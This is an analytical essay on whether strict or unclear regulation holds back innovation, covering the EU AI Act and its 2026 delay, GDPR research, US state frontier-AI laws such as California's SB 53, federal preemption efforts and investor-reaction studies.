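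*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the whole literature and finds that most but not all studies report harm to firms. It also lists problems the studies share, including poor control groups, uneven enforcement, and the law's own effect on how much data researchers can see. Even so, the evidence that the GDPR reduced funding for young firms and the number of new apps is fairly strong. That evidence supports the case against rules that are both strict and unclear, but it gives much less indication of what a clear version of the same law would have done.

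### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that the draft's system for assessing products comes from EU product safety law, the tradition that also produced the medical device rules. The Act bans a few practices and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, but its heaviest rules for ordinary products apply to high-risk systems.

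A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is on the Act's list. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. The maker of a CV-sorting program must manage its risks throughout its life, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, make sure a person can oversee and override it, and have a quality management system. The firm then assesses the product against the requirements, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database.

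For most uses on the list, the maker carries out this assessment itself. No notified body has to certify the product, so there can be no queue for certification like the one under the MDR. A firm can launch as soon as it decides it has complied, but an authority might disagree years later.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify that the system complies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), on the trade site Auton AI News, reports a higher Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems. A firm without a quality management system would also have to set one up, at a cost of €193,000 to €330,000 according to a 2021 study for the Commission. That cost is the same whether the firm sells one system or twenty,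 so it is hardest on start-ups.

Even the higher figures are far below the €3.9 million of staff time that device makers reported for their European certificates. If these figures are roughly right, a known cost of this size would stop few projects. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to wait, uncertainty between two low costs made no difference, because the project was worth building either way. Uncertainty about the AI Act should therefore hold back investment only if firms fear something much more expensive than the Commission's estimates, such as an order to withdraw the product or a fine. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

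### Duties without standards

Firms had reason to be unsure what the Act required because it describes many duties in general terms. Training data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker of a CV-sorting program can't tell from this wording whether a program that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants is accurate enough, or how to measure the errors.

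Technical standards were supposed to answer such questions. Once a standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that any firm following it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards are voluntary, but a firm that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough. Like the FDA's guidance on heart devices, a standard makes it easier to predict what will satisfy the legal requirement without changing the requirement itself.

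The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated, describes delays in the standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and they were still working on the rest. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so firms would have had to comply before any of these standards existed. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that this worried businesses.

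For some products, late standards would also have made the rules stricter. A firm that sells a remote face-recognition system can assess its own product only if it follows the official standards. Without them, it has to use a notified body, which costs more and takes longer.

Some firms were unsure whether the high-risk rules covered them. *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, an opinion article published by the FII Institute, contrasts the Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk with a study in which nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought theirs were. Start-ups may work on sensitive uses more often than other firms, which could explain some of the gap. If other start-ups wrongly thought their systems were high-risk, they were planning for costs they would not have to pay.

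### The 2026 amendment and its new dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules would have started to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than a final deadline. Firms would have known only the latest possible start date. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, according to the EEAS press statement *Artificial Intelligence*.

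| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The old rules would have applied 34 days after the Council's vote. For more than seven months, firms had known that a delay was likely but not certain, so a firm that needed half a year to comply had to start before it knew whether the delay would pass.

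The Commission argues that the new dates will help ensure that standards and support tools are in place before the rules apply. This is a good argument, because a firm that had to comply in August 2026 would have paid to interpret vague requirements, and might then have paid again to match a standard that interpreted them differently. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to decide on loans, were pleased. The fixed dates are also clearer than the sliding ones the Commission had proposed.

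In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels, by delaying it, "only bought (itself) more time". The amendment did take AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope, create a way to remove overlaps with other product laws, and require the Commission to give firms more guidance. But the main duties for a CV-sorting program are unchanged and will apply 16 months later. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, summarises interviews in which companies and trade bodies called the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated.

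The delay also penalised firms that had prepared early. If a firm spent €40,400 to comply by August 2026, spending the money 16 months earlier than necessary cost it only about €4,800 at a discount rate of 10%. It loses more if the standards later require it to redo the work, or if a competitor that did nothing uses the time to sell a cheaper product. Both firms have now seen that deadlines can move, so it makes sense to prepare late for the next one. The EU's repeated extensions for medical devices gave firms the same reason to wait.

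The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), advised clients to keep planning for the new deadlines. Whether firms follow such advice depends largely on the standards bodies. If those bodies publish most of the remaining standards in the first half of 2027, firms will have a few months or more to use them, and the delay will have made the rules clearer without weakening them. If not, the EU will have to choose again between applying unclear rules and postponing them, and firms will expect it to postpone. On balance, the delay was better than applying the rules in August 2026 with no standards, but the Commission could have avoided much of the doubt by proposing it when the standards missed their first deadline in April 2025.

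### How investors reacted to the AI Act

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so most direct evidence about the Act comes from share prices. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, examines how share prices reacted when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Shares gained more in firms that had a larger presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff faster. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with earlier experience of compliance, and neither firm size nor lobbying explained it. The paper calls this advantage "jurisdictional capital", meaning that a firm that knows the EU's rules can adapt to new ones more cheaply than its rivals.

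These firms also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less presence there. A strict law can therefore benefit some companies. But the study compares firms with one another, so it can't show whether the law raised or lowered total AI investment. Its results are also consistent with investors expecting the law to keep competitors out. The 2021 proposal was also quite different from the final Act, which added the rules for general-purpose models.

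Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176% in the three days around an announcement, a slightly negative reaction. Announcements that mentioned EU rules such as the AI Act did no better or worse than the others. This is only weak evidence that the Act doesn't matter to investors, because many of the announcements came before the Act existed, and the Act covers a company's AI whether or not an announcement mentions it.

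Forecasts of the Act's economic cost depend on their assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimated that national and EU rules together could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30%. This figure assumes that the rules would halve the effect of AI in the jobs and industries they cover, and the calculation is not evidence that they would.

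### The LSE study and its 2% figure

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi named the burden of regulation as one of the main reasons Europe trails the United States. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) dispute this in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, published by the London School of Economics in July 2026. They counted applications to the European Patent Office before and after the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), then repeated the count for patents they considered high quality.

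| Growth in patent applications | EU | US | Rest of the world | EU, high quality only | US, high quality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, around the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green technology, around the Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Core AI, around the AI Act proposal | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

Patenting in the EU grew in all three fields. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the laws suppressed innovation, and that regulation together with public funding increased it. They also estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in R&D spending as a share of the economy. The larger factors were divided capital markets, less high-tech industry, and lower public spending on research.

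The 2% figure comes from a separate analysis of R&D spending in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. It doesn't concern the Act, the GDPR or patents. The analysis measures strictness with a general index of how far a country's rules restrict competition in its markets, which doesn't measure how demanding or clear the EU's AI rules are. The exact estimate is 1.7%, and the data are compatible with anything from −4.0% to 9.7%. The shares of all six factors add up to about 155%, so the 2% is not part of a total of 100%.

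The patent comparison for AI is weaker evidence than it appears because its "after" period is a single year, 2021. The Commission proposed the Act that April, three years before the EU adopted it, and patents filed in 2021 came mostly from earlier research. When Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries, the difference for AI was well within the range expected from chance. They acknowledge that one year of data cannot support stronger claims.

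Patents also miss much of the innovation in software, and a law that stops a company from launching a chatbot may have no effect on its patents. For the GDPR, the study counted patents in computer security and encryption. Demand for these technologies should rise when a law requires firms to protect data, as Chen and colleagues also found. The count leaves out products that the GDPR might discourage, such as the apps that Janßen and colleagues studied.

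The definition of quality probably favours Europe as well. A patent counts as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. A team of inventors from Munich, Vienna and Prague meets that test, but one from Boston, Austin and Seattle doesn't. The GDPR result depends on this filter, because when all patents are counted, European privacy patents grew only half as fast as American ones.

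The effect of public money is the hardest to separate from the effect of regulation. The EU introduced the Green Deal and the AI Act at about the same time as large subsidies, including €43 billion for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević found that the laws and the subsidies moved together too closely to estimate their effects separately. They therefore treat the GDPR, which came with no such funding, as the best test of regulation alone, but the GDPR result is also the one that depends on the filter.

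The study is still useful evidence against the strongest claims about Europe. R&D spending as a share of the economy rose in the EU after each of the three laws. The gap with the United States widened gradually, from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, with no jump when a law arrived. Europe was behind for reasons that predate all three laws. The data end in 2023, so they can't show whether the AI Act will widen the gap.

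### AI products withheld from Europe

Patents and R&D figures would not show a company that invents a product and then keeps it out of Europe. Since 2023 several large American companies have done so, or have delayed a launch:

| Company | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Launched its chatbot Bard in July 2023, about two months after most other countries | GDPR |
| Apple | Announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features, and brought them to iPhones in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
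| Meta | Announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text | Chiefly the GDPR |
| X | Restricted the use of Europeans' posts to train its AI | GDPR |

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, until it had changed its privacy notices and controls.

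None of these companies singled out the AI Act, whose high-risk rules had not started to apply. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to make some of their features work with rivals' products. Apple has objected to that requirement itself, so its delay seems to be at least partly a response to how strict the law is. Companies also have an incentive to withhold products publicly, because doing so puts pressure on lawmakers.

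Meta's case is more informative about clarity. Meta had complained of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, and in 2024 it paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened. That December the European Data Protection Board published an opinion on when AI developers can rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent to use personal data. Meta cited the opinion in April 2025 when it announced that it would go ahead with the training. The opinion had clarified the law without changing its text. It may also have been more lenient than Meta had feared. Meta still didn't license its new image-and-text models to European companies.

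The FII Institute's article cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. These figures combine the EU with the UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, so they can't show how much of this the Act caused.

Europeans can also lose access to an AI model because of rules made elsewhere. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how Anthropic suspended its new model Fable after the US government imposed export controls. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including users in the United States, to be sure it complied.

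## 2023 to 2026: Safety rules for the most capable AI models

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful AI models. Developers would have needed permission before releasing a model, much as a heart valve needs premarket approval (PMA). California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but none of them requires that permission. They mainly require developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of what they find, and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest American proposals failed and that the ones that passed resemble what large developers were already doing.

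### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, as well as some versions modified at a cost of at least $10 million. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that a model would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also had to be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. If a breach caused serious harm, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

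The bill was strict, and its most important duty, to take "reasonable care", was unclear. A developer could tell whether it had met the $100 million spending threshold, but not exactly what reasonable care required. A court would have decided that, probably after a disaster. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that lawmakers could not easily update the threshold, so it might come to cover routine work and miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities more efficiently.

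Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes him as objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and as warning that small models could be equally dangerous. Both objections concern what the bill required and of whom, not whether its requirements were clear.

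Newsom commissioned an expert report, and a year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law starts on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers topics including how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that risk and protect the model from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers publish only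 basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

The report is due by the time the model is released, and the law adds no approval delay, so a developer can launch a model the same day it finishes the report. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, puts the penalty at up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to all of the law's requirements.

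SB 53 has clear paperwork requirements but almost no requirements for how safe a model has to be. The law is lenient mostly because each developer controls how strict it is. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and must then write, implement and comply with its own framework. A company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, which gives companies a reason to word their commitments cautiously. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

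The compute threshold is clear to developers but less clear to outsiders. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI. The law could cover more than these two companies, because it also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders may underestimate.

### New York and Illinois

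New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter in its early versions, which required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and covered some cheaper models that developers had trained to imitate larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 without those provisions. It now has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. They have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases and 24 hours in urgent ones. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

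Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires developers to use outside evaluators, which makes it the strictest of the three state laws on this point. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This support is notable because the think tank usually favours lighter regulation, but disclosure is the least demanding part of these laws.

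### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can apply these stricter rules to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough. Epoch AI's count suggests that about 18 models were above the higher threshold in May 2026, six times as many as were above the American one.

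The Act states these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can cite it as proof of compliance. The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. It covers more risks than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation. It also requires companies to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

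The order in which these rules took effect helped companies. The code was published in July 2025, the duties began that August, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so developers knew the details for a year before anyone could fine them. Makers of high-risk systems did not get a year like this. The 2026 amendment postponed their rules but did not change the date for frontier models.

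Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

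| Rule | Who has the main duties | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Required | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Disclose whether used | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
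| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Disclose whether used | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office selects | Required by the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of revenue or €15 million |

The European rules are the strictest of those in force, and the code makes them reasonably clear for companies that sign it. A company that doesn't sign has only the Act's broad wording to go by. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and that it went beyond the Act. Making the code clearer would not address the second objection.

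### Washington against the states

Preemption is a federal rule's power to override state rules on the same matter. Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws but has not done so. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws from a large budget bill. That November, House Republican leaders were considering a second attempt through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The second attempt also failed.

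On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this.

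Colorado passed a law in 2024 to govern automated decisions in areas such as hiring, then delayed it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with a notice-based version, which EPIC said removed important safety and testing provisions. Companies that had prepared for the original law had spent money on requirements that no longer exist.

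The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July version would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

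The bill would replace those state laws with stricter rules. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside verifier with constant access to their records. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of up to 90 days on a final one.

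Parts of the bill would make the rules clearer as well as stricter. It would make these emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, and developers could challenge the orders in court. Current policy is less predictable. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding software flaws, the White House considered requiring a safety process before release, then settled in June on voluntary early access for the government. On 12 June it also imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable that led Anthropic to suspend Fable. The bill might not prevent similar export controls, because officials could again rely on trade law.

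Its central safety test is much vaguer. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains, and there is no accepted way to calculate this. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Europe's standards bodies missed a two-year deadline for a comparable job, so these requirements would probably be late too.

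None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven AI bills had left committee and none had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Democrats won the House in November. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones standing. At the start of December 2026, the three state frontier laws still stand. The federal government has promised to challenge state AI laws in general but has not displaced these three.

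### Two sources of doubt

Business groups argue that dozens of different state laws make it impossible to plan. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce points to more than 1,100 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and says a national company has to follow the most restrictive state's rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described the problem as "fifty different directions", in a remark quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a congressional hearing that Colorado's governor had asked Congress to override the state's own law.

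Bills are not laws, though, and frontier developers face only a small patchwork of state rules. A company can satisfy all three states on the main points by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and hiring an outside evaluator. Crenshaw's complaint about the most restrictive state is about strictness rather than clarity, because a company that must follow the strictest rule knows which rule that is. The main uncertainty is what other states will pass next year, and it is greater for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where states are regulating many different things.

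The order against state laws also creates uncertainty, because it doesn't define which laws are too onerous and lawsuits take years. Until courts rule, a developer in California has to obey SB 53 while the federal government may be trying to abolish laws like it. The theory of waiting predicts that a promised change holds back investment most when people expect it soon, and the federal government has been promising one since early 2025.

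Neither source of doubt is likely to decide whether the largest developers train a model. With or without SB 53, their compliance costs are tiny compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As in the earlier example, a firm has no reason to wait when both possible outcomes are cheap. It does have a reason to delay spending on compliance, such as hiring the auditors that Illinois requires. Uncertainty about whether the government will let a company sell the finished model could affect a training run, but the fight over state disclosure laws has little effect on that uncertainty.

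### What developers, investors and safety groups want

Developers were divided over SB 53. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with its sponsors, the safety groups Encode Justice and Secure AI Project. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other industry associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic had already published its own proposal, which would have applied only to the largest developers and would not have required them to protect models from theft. A company that already publishes safety plans takes on little extra burden when the law makes its rivals do the same, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence about strict rules than it might seem.

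Some start-ups asked Congress for the moratorium, arguing that inconsistent state laws would break small companies, but the frontier laws' revenue threshold largely exempts them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Courts have long limited state laws that interfere with trade across the country, even when Congress has passed nothing. Applying that limit to AI model laws would settle the question, but only after litigation.

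Safety groups want federal rules but object to losing state ones. The Institute for Law & AI said that the House draft should not pass as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It disagrees with the draft's sponsors about how strict the single standard should be. Obernolte said the July bill would "provide developers with clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Floor preemption would reduce that clarity, because someone would have to decide whether each state law is more protective than the federal one.

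The developers have also begun to propose limits to one another. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A numerical limit is attractive because it is easy to foresee, but if the number stops tracking danger, the limit has to change and developers again have to guess what it will be.

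An agreement among labs might also be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Unclear competition law may therefore discourage investment in safety. A statute that imposed the same limits on everyone would remove that risk.

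### The Brookings argument

The best-known recent case for clear rules is *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, by Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) of New York University, which the Brookings Institution published in April. They accept that the evidence on regulation itself is mixed, but argue that uncertainty about rules is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself", and that the order against state laws may therefore do the damage it was meant to prevent. They recommend stable national laws, predictable enforcement, trial schemes in which regulators and firms test rules together, and help for small companies.

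There is good evidence that uncertainty about rules does harm, much of it from medicine, including Stern's work on first devices and the study of nanomedicine. But neither compared strict rules with lenient ones, so they cannot show whether uncertainty does more harm than strictness.

Testing the comparison in the article's title would require a study that varies both of the things compared, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen don't cite one. They attribute the shift from radical to incremental products after Europe's data protection law partly to uncertainty, though higher costs could explain it equally well. Another of their examples concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which is very different from uncertainty about safety rules. Their evidence that regulation itself costs money includes the 8% fall in profits from the early draft by Chen and colleagues, not the smaller figure in the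 published version.

Other research is harder to reconcile with their view. Akey and colleagues found that ordinary economic conditions explain most of the link between policy uncertainty and investment, and Atanassov and colleagues found more research spending around close elections, so uncertainty does not "consistently" undermine innovation. Rogers found a jump in patents after the FDA eased its rules, which is evidence against the idea that strictness barely matters, even if clearer requirements caused part of the increase.

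A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If firms are waiting because they are unsure about a costly rule, a government can remove the uncertainty without lowering its standards. That is a good reason to object to a federal order that starts years of lawsuits, but it doesn't show that every clear rule, however strict, would do less harm than a vague one.

### Evidence from American companies

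In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail for an early experiment on this question, published as *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior* (2020). Each manager read a randomly assigned short text. One group read about AI's promise with no mention of regulation. The others read about a proposed general AI law, their industry's own regulator, existing laws that already apply to AI, or California's privacy law. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for.

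| What managers read about | Change in planned uses of AI, compared with no regulation |
|---|---|
| A proposed general AI law | −15% |
| Their industry's own regulator | −9% (could be chance) |
| Existing laws that already cover AI | −16% |
| California's privacy law | −11% |

The text about existing laws had the largest effect and the text about a specific regulator had the smallest, but the gaps between the groups are well within the margin of error. The text about existing laws imposed nothing new and described possible lawsuits in general terms, so managers may have been reacting to a vague risk. The smaller effect of the regulator text would fit the idea that a familiar, specific rule worries companies less. However, the transport version of that text was also about removing barriers to self-driving cars, so the group's average is a poor measure of how managers respond to a clear demand.

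Reading about regulation did not change how much managers planned to spend on AI overall, or the share for research and development (R&D). Managers who read about the general law planned to spend about three percentage points more of the budget on developing an AI strategy and about two points less on training staff. All four texts made managers rate safety and accidents as more important. These are stated plans from before ChatGPT existed, and managers typically spent seven minutes on the survey. The results apply more to companies that use AI than to companies that build it.

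Gies College of Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025) summarises two studies of how companies responded to state and city AI laws, by William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois. In one, the laws reduced companies' risk, apparently because companies hired executives to watch for harm from AI, which reassured investors. In the other, the laws reduced innovation, largely because they were inconsistent and left companies unsure of what they could do.

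The two results may be linked. New products often fail, so a company that develops fewer of them will also be less risky, even if nobody has become better at preventing harm. Inconsistency is a plausible explanation, since most of these laws were narrow and cheap to follow. However, the summary gives no effect sizes, and "piecemeal" laws can reduce innovation by banning some uses as well as by confusing people. These are the most relevant American studies so far, but they cover the years before any state had a law on frontier models.

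*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) compares the share performance of companies that talked more and less about AI on their calls with analysts. In the ten trading days after President Biden's executive order on AI safety of 30 October 2023, shares in the companies that talked most about AI did 1.84% worse than shares in those that talked least. Most of that gap came from large companies. After the launch of ChatGPT the year before, the first group had done 1.49% better, mostly because of smaller companies.

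Shen attributes the first result to regulatory uncertainty. But the order also announced new requirements, such as reporting to the government on the most powerful models, and investors may have been reacting to those. This is also a single event, and other news in those ten days could have moved the same shares. Shen also found that shares in large companies with high AI exposure returned 0.67% to 0.99% a month more between 2009 and 2024 than standard models predict, and interprets this as the extra return investors demand for bearing regulatory risk. If that is right, uncertain rules raise the cost of capital for such companies. But large AI companies also did much better in those years than almost anyone expected, which would produce the same figures.

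A much larger fall came after the elections of November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the following days and links it to Democrats winning both chambers of Congress. If investors sold because they expected tougher rules, the sell-off is evidence that they think strict rules would reduce profits. It can't show that the rules would reduce investment, because a clear rule could lower a project's value and still get it built sooner, as in the earlier example.

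### A boom alongside new rules

Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, about $9 billion into Chinese ones and about $4.5 billion into British ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Vinals Musquera and Brennen. Opponents of regulation blame Europe's small share on its rules, while supporters point out that California has the world's leading labs and also passed the first American law on frontier AI.

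California's AI boom doesn't show that its rules are harmless. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, long after investors had committed most of the money, and it requires little that the leading developers weren't already doing. Investment might also have been higher without the law, but nobody can observe that. Investors who expect enormous returns will build even under rules that would stop an ordinary project, so harm from regulation is hardest to see during a boom. It would show up first in smaller companies and in products withheld from one market, and industry-wide totals hide both.

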